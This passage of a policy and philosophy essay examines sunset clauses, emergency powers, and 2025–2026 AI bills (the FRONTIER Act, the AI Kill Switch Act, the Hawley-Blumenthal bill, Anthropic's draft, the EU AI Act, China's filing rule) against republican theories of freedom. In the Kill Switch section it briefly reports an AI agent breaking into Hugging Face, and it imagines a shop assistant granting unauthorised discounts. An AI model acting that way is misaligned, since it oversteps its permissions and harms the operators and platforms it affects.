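Part of the dispute had little to do with surveillance. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames President Trump for tying renewal to a voting bill that he couldn't pass. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats opposed an extension after he chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. The Democrats' objection is more relevant because it concerns who would hold the power, though a republican theorist would rather limit the power than rely on finding a trustworthy person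 to hold it.

Collection under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed because a court approves it once a year, and the current approval runs until 17 March 2027. In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the messages collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. But the lapse has affected the bargaining over renewal. Jim Himes, a senior House Democrat who wants a quick renewal, expects a "very different" law if Congress waits until his party takes control in January. Some supporters want to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, in which case legislators who want a warrant requirement would probably have to vote against the whole bill to object.

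### Emergencies that the president renews

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. This resembles a sunset clause, except that the person who holds the power also renews it. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979. The Act also requires Congress to consider each emergency every six months, but Congress ignored this duty for decades.

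Under the National Emergencies Act, Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that such votes had no legal force, so Congress changed the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 the House voted 245–182 and the Senate 59–41 to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House's attempt to override him got only 248 of the 286 votes it needed. A true expiry date avoids this difficulty because the power ends unless Congress renews it, so the president cannot extend it with a veto.

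Emergency powers can also keep an expired law's controls in force. The statute behind American export controls lapsed in August 2001. President George W. Bush declared an emergency and continued the controls under a different law, and he and his successors renewed the emergency every year. Export controls depended on that emergency for 17 years, until the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date. An AI licensing law with a sunset clause would need to bar officials from continuing the same controls under another statute, or a president could keep them going in the same way.

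### Plumbers in Texas

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and about half the states followed within a few years. In Texas, which has one of the best-known systems, a commission of ten legislators and two members of the public has reviewed state agencies since 1977, usually every 12 years. Its staff publish a report, the commission holds hearings and makes recommendations, and the agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. Texas has closed more than 90 agencies this way, but it moved the work of over half of them elsewhere.

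In 2019 the commission recommended moving the licensing of plumbers to a larger agency. Legislators couldn't agree, and the plumbing board was due to close. Governor Greg Abbott kept it open until 2021 by executive order, saying that Texas still needed plumbers to recover from Hurricane Harvey, which had struck in 2017. That year the state's medical board had also needed a bill to stay open, and the lieutenant governor used that bill as leverage for a special session on which toilets transgender people could use, an issue unrelated to doctors' licences.

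Still, the Texas reviews give legislators a public report on each agency, which the National Emergencies Act never did. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt reports that laws putting whole agencies up for renewal are associated with the most consistent gains, though the gains vary widely between states. Quandt finds that sunset laws work best when agencies believe they might really expire and legislators have to make an active choice. Earlier, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi was less impressed and guessed that states had abolished only trivial rules they would have repealed anyway.

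### Temporary laws and their critics

Gersen favours temporary laws mainly because legislators who know little about a problem are likely to make mistakes in their first law, and a second vote lets them use what they have learned. Gersen thinks this matters most for newly recognised risks. People tend to overestimate a danger after a vivid event, and politicians find it hard to do nothing. A temporary law lets them act immediately and postpone the long-term commitment until the fear has faded. AI fits this description well, though fear may also be what first makes legislators take a real danger seriously.

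Gersen also expects expiry dates to make lobbyists more honest, because a company that misleads legislators must face them again when the law comes up for renewal. But in his own case study, the coming expiry did not make insurers' testimony more complete. In 2002 Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism for three years. Industry witnesses told Congress that terrorism was uniquely uninsurable, unlike earthquakes and hurricanes, but insurers had spent years asking for the same kind of help with natural disasters.

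Companies may also wait for a temporary law to end. If a developer expects a testing rule to disappear in three years, it may put off building a proper testing laboratory. The rule would then achieve little, and legislators might let it lapse even though a permanent version would have worked.

Gersen finds mixed evidence on whether legislators take renewal seriously. Congress kept a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it barely affected hiring, but let a ban on some assault weapons expire in 2004. Kysar (2011) is more critical, arguing in *Lasting legislation* that sunset clauses generally lack the benefits claimed for them and harm the political process. If Kysar is right, an AI agency could survive several renewals without anyone examining how it treats applicants, although legislators would still have had the chance to end it.

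Renewal may also be weak evidence of what legislators think of a law. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on the permanent policy that would apply if the temporary law ended. For example, on a strictness scale from 0 (no AI law) to 10, the current licensing law might be at 8, while the legislator with the deciding vote prefers 5. That legislator would vote to renew, because the current law is 3 points from 5 and having no law is 5 points away. If expiry instead brought back a milder law at 4, only 1 point away, the same legislator would let the current law lapse.

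### Three years and nine doublings

The right interval between votes depends on how quickly the technology changes. Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*T*/*d*</sup> over a term of *T* months. If it doubles every four months, it doubles nine times in a three-year term and grows by a factor of 512. If the best model could complete 16-hour tasks when the law passed, the best model at expiry could complete tasks of about 8,200 hours, or roughly four working years.

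That figure is very uncertain. In 2025 METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, estimated that the doubling time over the previous six years was about seven months. More recent estimates are between three and four months. The table shows how much this matters.

| Time between votes | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
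| 1 year | 16 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 3 years | 4,096 | 512 | 35 |

Nobody knows whether the trend will last three years, and METR already considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. A model that can do longer tasks isn't necessarily more dangerous. But even the slowest column suggests that legislators voting on a three-year term can't know much about the models their law will cover when the term ends.

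A one-year term would keep pace better with AI development. But annual renewals under the National Emergencies Act have become routine, and an annual fight like the one over section 702 would leave developers constantly unsure of the law. If the agency revises its numerical criteria every six months, as suggested earlier, the legislature could vote every two or three years on whether the agency should keep its powers.

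Lawmakers could also tie reviews to events, such as a model passing a certain capability test or an attack that kills people, so that the law returns to the legislature when something has changed. But somebody has to decide whether the event has happened, and officials who want to avoid a review could choose a test that no model passes. A review straight after an attack would also take place when people were most frightened, and Gersen hopes temporary laws will outlast that fear. A fixed date is cruder but much harder to manipulate, so event triggers work better for bringing the vote forward than for replacing the date.

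### When a safeguard lapses

In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to extend a programme that made chemical plants guard against terrorist attack. One senator objected to passing the extension quickly, Congress ran out of time, and the programme expired. Congress had not restored it two years later.

Expiry gives opponents an advantage that has nothing to do with the strength of their arguments. The three largest AI companies would find it hard to persuade Congress to repeal a popular licensing law, but 41 senators or a crowded legislative calendar might be enough to stop its renewal. If the law lapses, patients whose hospitals are vulnerable to attack will once again depend on the developers' goodwill. Pettit's equally shared control doesn't fit well with a rule that lets a minority end a protection most people want, or with a permanent power that a president and a third of one house can preserve.

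Staggering the expiry dates would reduce the damage. The power to block a model in an emergency might expire after one year, the testing rules after three, and the duty to get a licence after five, so that one deadlock couldn't end all three. The most intrusive power would come up for renewal most often, as a republican would want. But legislators would face a deadline almost every year and might start renewing the parts without reading them.

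A fallback rule determines what happens if the vote fails. If the old power continues, as collection under section 702 has since June, officials lose little and have less reason to compromise. If nothing replaces it, the public loses its protection. An AI law could fall back to something milder, such as a duty to notify officials before release and publish test results, with a judge's order required to block a model. This would be close to the fallback of 4 on the strictness scale. Legislators who disliked the full system could then vote against it without leaving the public unprotected. The law should also specify whether conditions on existing licences survive, or developers and officials will litigate the question.

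Lawmakers could also make renewal depend on a published review, and the dispute over section 702 shows why they might want to. Banner and Backbone notes that the administration has sent Congress four compliance reports without declassifying any of them. The administration also missed a September deadline to declassify a court ruling that criticised how analysts search Americans' messages. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion piece, argues that officials are hiding misuse while telling Congress that the safeguards work. Whether or not that is fair, legislators and voters can't properly judge a power when they can't read the main evidence about it.

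For AI licensing, the review should report how many applications officials refused, how long decisions took, how often appeals succeeded and which dangers the tests found, with a secret annex only for details that would help an attacker. An earlier legislature can't force a later one to wait for the review, since a new law can override the old condition. But it can make the agency's power end early if the review doesn't appear. If it does, officials shouldn't write the review, because a president who disliked licensing could end it by not publishing. An auditor who answers to the legislature would be better, and could ask the six-person laboratory what happened to its application.

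## How AI laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 fare

Most of the AI laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 would never come back to legislators automatically. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced that September by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, is an exception. Its testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about two-million-fold in that time.

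Two bipartisan bills followed in the House of Representatives in July 2026. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier model in an emergency. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a company to shut down a model after an incident. In October, Anthropic circulated its own draft law (The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). Congress has passed none of these proposals, but the EU's AI Act and China's filing rule for public AI services are already in force.

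Few of these measures are licensing laws in the strict sense, since most let a company release a model and then give officials the power to stop it. Republican political theorists care about that power as much as about a licence. The table compares who holds it and who can check it. Dashes mark two points that the Straits Times report leaves open.

| Measure | Who decides | Criterion | Reasons | Court | Who else can object | Expiry |
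|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Secretary | Developer has joined the testing programme and supplied what officials request | Test report for the developer | Ordinary federal courts, with no deadline | No special route | Programme ends after 7 years |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Written, and the developer sees the evidence | District court in Washington, but only after a final order | No special route | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days; the power doesn't |
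| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A listed kind of incident has happened | Report to Congress | Appeals court in Washington, with no deadline for a ruling | No special route | None |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge, at the government's request | Same harm figures as the FRONTIER Act | Government has to persuade the judge | Before the block | – | – |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Written, usually after the developer has replied | EU General Court, after the decision, with no deadline | Companies building on the model can complain to the Commission | None |
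| China's filing rule | Cyberspace Administration | Published tests and political content rules | Required if the filing is incomplete | Chinese courts, which aren't independent | No special route | None |

### A test with no pass mark

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, anyone who trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to join an Energy Department testing programme. The department could ask for the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

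The department would test the model and report the risks it found, but the bill sets no standard that a model must meet. Under the bill as written, a developer could take part, receive an alarming report and still release the model immediately. Officials would, however, have real discretion over what material to demand. They could ask one company for its weights and a rival for a short summary, and the bill doesn't require them to explain the difference.

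The bill does not provide for a hearing or mention court review. Unlike export controls, it is not exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a developer could probably ask a judge to overturn an arbitrary demand. But fines would accrue during the case. A developer that lost after 171 days, the length of Anthropic's case in California, could owe at least $171 million, so most companies would hand over the weights.

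The bill's dates also cause problems. The ban on releasing a model outside the programme would apply at once, but the department would have 90 days to set the programme up. Read literally, the bill might therefore stop anyone from releasing a large model until the programme existed. The expiry clause ends the programme but doesn't mention the ban, so the ban could outlast it. A court would probably avoid both results, but it would be easier for Congress to fix the wording.

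The bill gives legislators more control over its threshold than any of the others, because the department can propose a new one, but it takes effect only if Congress passes a resolution approving it. The department must also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which may include licensing, within 360 days and update it every year. Legislators would then have test results when they vote on a permanent system, which is how Gersen recommends using temporary laws. The idea reappears in a 2026 U.S. Senate draft by Marsha Blackburn, which has a title with matching headings.

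A later Senate bill would have created an AI Safety Board with access to models for 45 days before release. Opponents blocked it in September 2026. Forty-five days is most of the seven weeks that a leading model usually stays ahead. Still, a fixed wait that applies to everyone gives officials little power over any one company. A republican theorist would worry about what happens after the 45 days, and whether the board could ask one developer to wait longer.

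### Forty-five days without a judge

The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organisations rather than AI developers. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one of these organisations to assess its safety work. Smaller developers would have lighter duties, and a laboratory with six employees would normally have none, because it couldn't afford to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

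The bill's computing threshold counts operations from later improvements as well as the first training run, which settles one argument about such thresholds. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, they would have to give 180 days' notice, and any change would apply only to later duties. These limits make it hard to adjust the threshold to cover a particular rival.

Under the emergency power in Section 8, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, and would have to explain in writing any decision to skip this step. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days and would get to see all the information behind the order. The government would have to show that adequate evidence supports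 the order. Every order would state the conditions for ending it, and Congress would receive a copy within three days.

If this had been the law in June, Anthropic would have received written reasons and seen the evidence. Commerce also couldn't have imposed the restriction "until further notice", because a provisional order lapses within 45 days and the Secretary can't issue a second one on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

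The main weakness is that no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March and the developer asks for a hearing the same day. The Secretary has until 31 March to decide and another week to issue a final order. If the developer sues on 7 April, the judge has until 17 April to set a timetable. That is 47 days after the provisional order, so a model that would have led for seven weeks would have two days of its lead left.

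Worse, the Secretary might let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, and then no court would rule on it. The June controls lasted 18 days, so they would have fitted easily within this period. The hearing is a limited substitute for court review because the Secretary can appoint the hearing officer and makes the final decision.

An exception covers claims that the section or the Secretary's authority violates the Constitution. It doesn't clearly cover a claim that a particular order punished a company for criticising the government, like the claim Anthropic won in California. A court might still hear such a claim, because judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims entirely, but the developer would first have to convince the court that the statute allows it.

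The criterion is also looser than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. So the harm itself could be years away, and the Secretary could find that a model poses an imminent risk because it might one day help somebody build a biological weapon.

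The bill also doesn't quite settle the dispute about what weaker models can do. It covers help with weapons that isn't publicly available, so Anthropic could have argued in June that a much smaller public model could write the same exploit. But the bill excludes information only if people can get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so Commerce could reply that Congress evidently meant to ignore what other models can do.

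Another clause creates a bad incentive. Before making a final finding, the Secretary must apply any testing methods the department has published. The department doesn't have to publish any, so a Secretary who wanted more discretion could publish none.

The bill's most valuable protection for developers is that section 8 would be the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order that bypassed section 8. But Lutnick's letter was about foreign military intelligence. Under the bill, an official could still send the same letter and argue that it rests on different grounds, though a judge might reject that argument as a pretext.

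### Shutting down after an incident

Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would require companies that sell access to the largest models to be able to shut them down, and it would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after a "covered incident."

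The Secretary could act only after an incident, not on a forecast alone, which removes a good deal of discretion. One kind of incident is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Outsiders can check a criterion like that. The Secretary's response must also be proportionate, and a judge could enforce that requirement.

But a model's pursuit of a goal its developer or operator didn't intend also counts as an incident, however little harm it causes. An AI shop assistant that gave customers unauthorised discounts might qualify. The breach that prompted the bill might not be covered, because incidents must happen outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. The June jailbreak probably wouldn't have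 counted either, since Amazon's researchers, rather than the model, were pursuing the goal.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force while it waits. A request not answered within five days counts as refused. The company can petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. A dispute reaches a judge far sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, though the court has no deadline to decide.

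After that, the bill places few limits on the Secretary. Orders have no end date, and the bill doesn't state what a company must do to get one lifted. A company accused of defying an order gets a hearing before it pays a fine of up to $20 million a day, but it gets no hearing on the shutdown. The Secretary would also rewrite the definitions of covered companies and covered technology by rule every year. The bill asks the Secretary to consider small businesses and exempts academic and non-commercial use, but it doesn't stop officials from extending the power to companies that Congress left out.

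### A judge first

Two days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the government a power over AI models like the Federal Aviation Administration's power over aircraft. Outside testers would examine the largest models for the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed "unacceptable risks" in those areas. Amodei wrote that there must be protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" but did not explain what it would be.

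Under Anthropic's October draft, the government could block a model only with a judge's approval, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to test them, publish their findings and submit to independent evaluation.

The draft protects developers much better than Amodei's essay did, but it's less clear that it protects everyone else as well. On the public evidence, the government could hardly have shown a judge that the June jailbreak put 50 people at imminent risk, so Fable 5 would have stayed online under the draft. That was probably the right result in June. But suppose officials learn on a Friday evening of a flaw they don't yet understand, and by Sunday criminals are using it against hospitals. Under the draft, the model stays available until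 officials can prove their case, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it can go offline while they investigate.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wrote on social media that the draft was "pretty reasonable" and went further than other leading laboratories had, but he considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The Straits Times notes that the draft would override some state laws, including California's, although Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Anthropic can answer that its draft is a strong federal law, but critics like Bullock doubt this.

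A republican has a further reason to be careful, because Anthropic would be writing a law that governs both the company and its competitors. The testing rule that three large companies wrote for everyone else had the same fault. But Anthropic can only propose a law. The draft's origin wouldn't make the law arbitrary if Congress heard from small laboratories, hospitals and rival companies before passing the draft unchanged. It might if legislators adopted the draft because nobody else could afford to write one.

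### The presumption in Brussels

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue in the notification that its model is an exception, which the Commission can accept or reject. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and its developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

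The presumption may be hard to rebut. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest online platforms, has a presumption with nearly the same wording. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tried to rebut it and failed, then sued in November 2023. A judge refused to suspend the decision in February 2024, and the General Court ruled against the company that July, eight months after it sued, even though the case was on a fast track.

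Except in urgent cases, the Commission must give a developer at least ten working days to respond before acting against it, and it must always state its exact grounds. These rights don't depend on nationality, so a laboratory in San Francisco can bring the same case as one in Paris. This is close to a right of challenge for people without a vote, which chip buyers in Warsaw lacked under the Diffusion Rule.

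The Commission can also restrict a model or order its developer to withdraw it. It can demand measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the Act doesn't set that condition for withdrawal, a more drastic step, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". EU courts require every measure to be proportionate, which gives developers some protection, but they would be better protected if the Act applied the condition to withdrawal too.

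Elected legislators and ministers from national governments wrote these rules, and the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. This gives the public real but distant control, since voters in Dublin who dislike how the Commission treats AI models can't do much about it at the next election.

Patients have slightly more recourse under EU law than under the American bills. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and companies that build products on a model can lodge complaints about its developer. A hospital that fears an attack can write to the Commission, as anyone can. If the Commission does nothing, the hospital will struggle to sue, because EU courts usually require a decision to affect the challenger directly and individually.

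### Published rules without elections

China's filing rule applies to generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The authorities have published more about the security assessment behind it than any of the American bills requires. Under 2024 guidance from a national standards committee, a company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The general rules on filing algorithms give officials 30 working days to accept a filing or explain what is missing.

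A developer of a translation tool in Shenzhen may therefore have a clearer idea of what officials want than Anthropic did in June. This counts somewhat in the Chinese system's favor under Lovett's test.

But the test also covers political content. Unacceptable answers include anything that incites subversion of state power or harms the country's image, and officials can stretch either phrase to cover a great deal. On paper, a company can ask for reconsideration or sue, but the Communist Party directs both the courts and the Cyberspace Administration, so nothing outside the Party reliably holds officials to the published numbers. If the Party wanted a popular chatbot gone, a 96% score would not protect it. Lovett's test requires the rules to be effective, so China's system fails it too, though developers of politically uncontroversial products are less at officials' mercy than they would be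 with no published test.

If China had independent courts that enforced the 90% rule exactly, the system would pass Lovett's test, apart from the vague political criteria, but fail both of Pettit's. Chinese citizens would still have no equal share in deciding which answers count as unacceptable, and no safe way to argue that the list is wrong.

### Prospects in Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in committee. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants it passed before this Congress ends.

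The FRONTIER Act will probably change first. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for safety disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The bar has no end date, though an earlier draft would have ended it after three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet but thought it would do more harm than good because of its effect on state laws. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter rules, but the revised text hadn't appeared by the end of the month.

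This dispute matters to republicans because state legislatures give people a second place to seek protection. If Congress blocks the states and then fails to supervise developers properly, a hospital in California loses a legislature it could influence.

Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, four votes short of ending a filibuster (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Jones Walker, in *AI After The Midterms* (2026), expects little new AI law without the president's signature, since neither majority is near the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support from both parties for several safety measures but calls their scope and timing uncertain. The FRONTIER Act faces a special difficulty because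 the president would have to sign a law that reduces his own power.

For now, American officials still have the export-control powers they used in June. In August, *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reported that officials had finished the review framework that June's executive order called for but hadn't published its text.

### Repairing the weakest parts

The letters need attention first because they are already law. Congress could widen the exclusivity clause in the FRONTIER Act to cover any order that restricts a model because of what it can do, whatever justification officials give. Officials could still use export controls against a company that shipped weights to a foreign army, but not to take a model away from everyone.

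The same bill could cut the provisional period from 45 days to 14, after which the order would expire unless a judge had extended it. This is a compromise between Anthropic's draft, which involves a judge before any block, and the present text, which may never involve one. Two weeks would have been enough to test whether weaker models could write the June exploit. Congress should also require the department to publish its testing methods before it can make a final finding, and should define "imminent" by when the harm is likely to happen.

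The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act could borrow several clauses from its rival, including the end dates, the written conditions for lifting an order and the developer's right to see the evidence. They could also add a minimum level of harm for every kind of incident. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill needs a fixed list of what officials may demand and a rule that fines don't build up while a developer is challenging a demand in good faith. A term of two or three years would also be better than seven.

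None of the three American bills gives third parties affected by a decision a special way to challenge it. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company must tell its users about a shutdown as far as practicable, so the rural clinic would at least learn why its translation tool had stopped working, but it would have no right to ask the Secretary for an exception. Congress could let users and hospital associations petition officials to lift an order or issue one, require a written answer within a few days, and let a judge review a refusal.

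## Whether checking compliance makes the objection empirical

Suppose Congress passes an AI licensing law with all these repairs. A republican could check which safeguards the law contains and whether officials comply with them. It seems odd that such an audit could answer an objection that is supposed to hold even if licensing works well. The puzzle goes away once we separate four questions.

1. Does licensing produce good results?
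2. Does the licensing system have the required checks?
3. Would those checks hold against an official bent on abusing the power?
4. How much control is enough?

The republican objection doesn't depend on how well licensing works, so proof that licensing had prevented attacks on hospitals wouldn't answer the objection, and proof that licensing was slow and useless wouldn't support it.

The objection depends on whether the checks exist, which anyone can investigate by finding out whether a court can reverse the refusal of a license or who can dismiss the head of the agency. It is harder to find out whether the checks would stop an abusive official, because they may never face one. But that is still a factual question, like whether a dam would survive a flood larger than any so far.

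The objection to licensing depends on facts but not on outcomes, and the same is true of objections to an unfair criminal trial. A conviction after an unfair trial is unsound even if the defendant committed the crime, but whether the trial was unfair depends on facts such as whether the judge took a bribe. An auditor can't refute the principle that uncontrolled power takes away freedom, but may be able to show that a particular office's power is controlled.

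Facts can't settle how much control is enough. If a court would reverse 95 of every 100 abusive refusals, someone still has to judge whether the other five are too many.

### Whether control is a matter of fact

An auditor can do this work only if people can recognise control without first agreeing about justice. Pettit claimed in 1997 that they can, because "the facts of the matter", including facts about local culture, determine whether interference is arbitrary. *The Determinacy of Republican Policy* (Pettit 2006) adds that people with different values should in principle be able to agree on whether domination is present and disagree only about how bad it is. For example, a libertarian and a supporter of strict regulation could agree that a court controls the agency that refused the six-person laboratory, even if only one of them likes the testing rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy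 compares this with plagiarism, which we can define without moral terms, as presenting someone else's academic work as our own, even if we think it is always wrong.

Pettit was replying to the philosopher Christopher McMahon, who holds that interference is non-arbitrary if citizens' shared interests justify it. But citizens often reasonably disagree about what those interests justify, so the government needs a fair procedure to decide. McMahon concludes that the outcome of that procedure determines what counts as arbitrary. If legislators settled the dispute about the four-million-dollar tests by such a procedure, the laboratory couldn't call the refusal arbitrary. Reasonable people disagree about nearly everything important in AI licensing, so on this view little of the republican objection would remain.

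Pettit thinks McMahon has this backwards. In Pettit's view, a policy is non-arbitrary because something forces the government to track the interests citizens share. Such a policy will probably pass proper procedures for that reason, but passing them doesn't make it non-arbitrary. Pettit expects even the best-designed state to dominate people sometimes, so citizens will always have possible grounds for complaint. The laboratory could still argue that although legislators followed every procedure, nothing forced them to consider small developers.

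This answers McMahon, but a critic can still ask which interests the government must track. Moen (2023), in *Republicanism and moralised freedom*, accepts that people might agree on which acts of interference are controlled once Pettit has explained his terms, but objects that those terms rest on a theory of justice. No government can serve everyone's personal interests, so the theory has to specify which ones to disregard. In an example of Ian Carter's, a convicted thief would like the state to imprison every thief except himself. Pettit calls such interests irrelevant, since nobody can expect a society to run that way. Moen thinks Pettit may well be right, but considers this a judgement about what is just.

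Moen finds a moral judgement even in the example of the drinks cupboard. In the morning the alcoholic wants the key kept from him, and in the evening he wants it back. When we say the friend who refuses to return it is following the alcoholic's will, we side with the morning preference. Ulysses's order to his crew raises the same difficulty.

Erin Kelly's *Review of Philip Pettit's Republicanism* makes the narrower point that a government without factions might still promote interests that some citizens don't recognise as their own, even if it is a plain fact whether a faction controls the government. An AI agency that no company had captured could likewise have an idea of safety that the laboratory's staff reject.

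Moen seems right that choosing a test involves values, but people can still apply the test by looking at facts. Legislators set a speed limit partly by deciding how many deaths to accept for faster journeys, yet a camera can measure whether a driver exceeded it. Two people who accept Pettit's test can investigate a licensing office together even if they disagree about most other moral questions. For people who accept Arnold and Harris's moralised test, checking compliance makes the objection only partly empirical.

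### Two agencies at 1 per cent

Carter and Kramer also question whether control matters once we know how likely interference is. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, argues that freedom as non-interference already accounts for everything republicans say about masters, if we count the combinations of things a person can do as well as each thing separately.

Suppose the laboratory can publish an article criticising the agency's director, or release its model, but can't do both, because the director would refuse a licence to a critic. The laboratory still has three of the four possible combinations (either one alone, or neither), but losing the fourth makes it less free, even though the director hasn't refused anything. If the laboratory isn't sure how the director would react, its loss of freedom depends on how likely a refusal is.

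Pettit thinks a view like this lets people make themselves free by flattery. In Kramer's answer, as Moen retells it, a bully called Barry lets Ernest eat a russet apple only after Ernest has flattered him for a while. Ernest doesn't gain a freedom by doing so, because he was always free to flatter Barry and then eat the apple, and Barry always prevented him from eating it without the flattery.

Shnayderman (2012), in *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom*, makes the factual claim this argument needs, that people exposed to arbitrary power are more likely to suffer interference later and so are already less free. Republicans would then be right that slaves of kindly masters are unfree but wrong about why. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, explains that he and Kramer were criticising what republicans mean by freedom, not the policies they recommend. Moen (2020),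 in *The Republican Dilemma*, examines Carter's claim that the two ideas of freedom, though different, lead to the same judgements about who is free and how to make people freer, and finds that it holds for Pettit's version.

I will use two imaginary agencies as an example. For each, let *w* be the chance that its head wrongly refuses the laboratory's application in a given year, and *r* the chance that a court reverses that refusal in time. The chance of a wrongful refusal that stands is *w*(1 − *r*).

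| | Kind head, no court | Unfriendly head, effective court |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the head wrongly refuses (*w*) | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that a court reverses in time (*r*) | 0% | 95% |
| Chance that a wrongful refusal stands | 1% | 1% |
| The same chance if the head always refuses | 100% | 5% |

If only this year's probability matters, the laboratory is equally free under both agencies. Republican theorists disagree because of the last row. At the first agency the laboratory's chances depend entirely on the head's attitude, while at the second even the most hostile head would usually fail.

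Carter and Kramer can reply that a sensible forecast includes the chance that the kind head leaves. Suppose each agency has a 10% chance this year of getting a new head who would always refuse the laboratory a licence. The chance of a wrongful refusal that stands is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%, for the first agency, and 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 1.4%, for the second. The forecast now supports having the court as strongly as a republican could want.

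The figures are equal only if the kind head will almost certainly never leave, change her mind or respond to flattery. Carter and Kramer would then have to accept that the laboratory is as free under her as under the court. Many people will feel that something is still missing, because the laboratory has no one to appeal to if she does refuse. But no country could set up an agency like this, so in practice both sides have reason to want the court.

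Carter and Kramer still disagree with republicans about what the objection to licensing amounts to. If Carter and Kramer are right, a government could answer it by recruiting kinder officials, provided that this reduced wrongful refusals enough. For a republican, the objection would remain because the laboratory would still have no control.

### Protection across changes of will

The laboratory's protection under the kind head isn't robust in the republican sense. Philosophers call this robustness modal because it requires protection to hold across a range of possible situations, or possible worlds. The laboratory is robustly protected if a wrongful refusal would fail under a head who takes bribes, one who resents the laboratory's founder, and one who comes to believe that small developers are dangerous.

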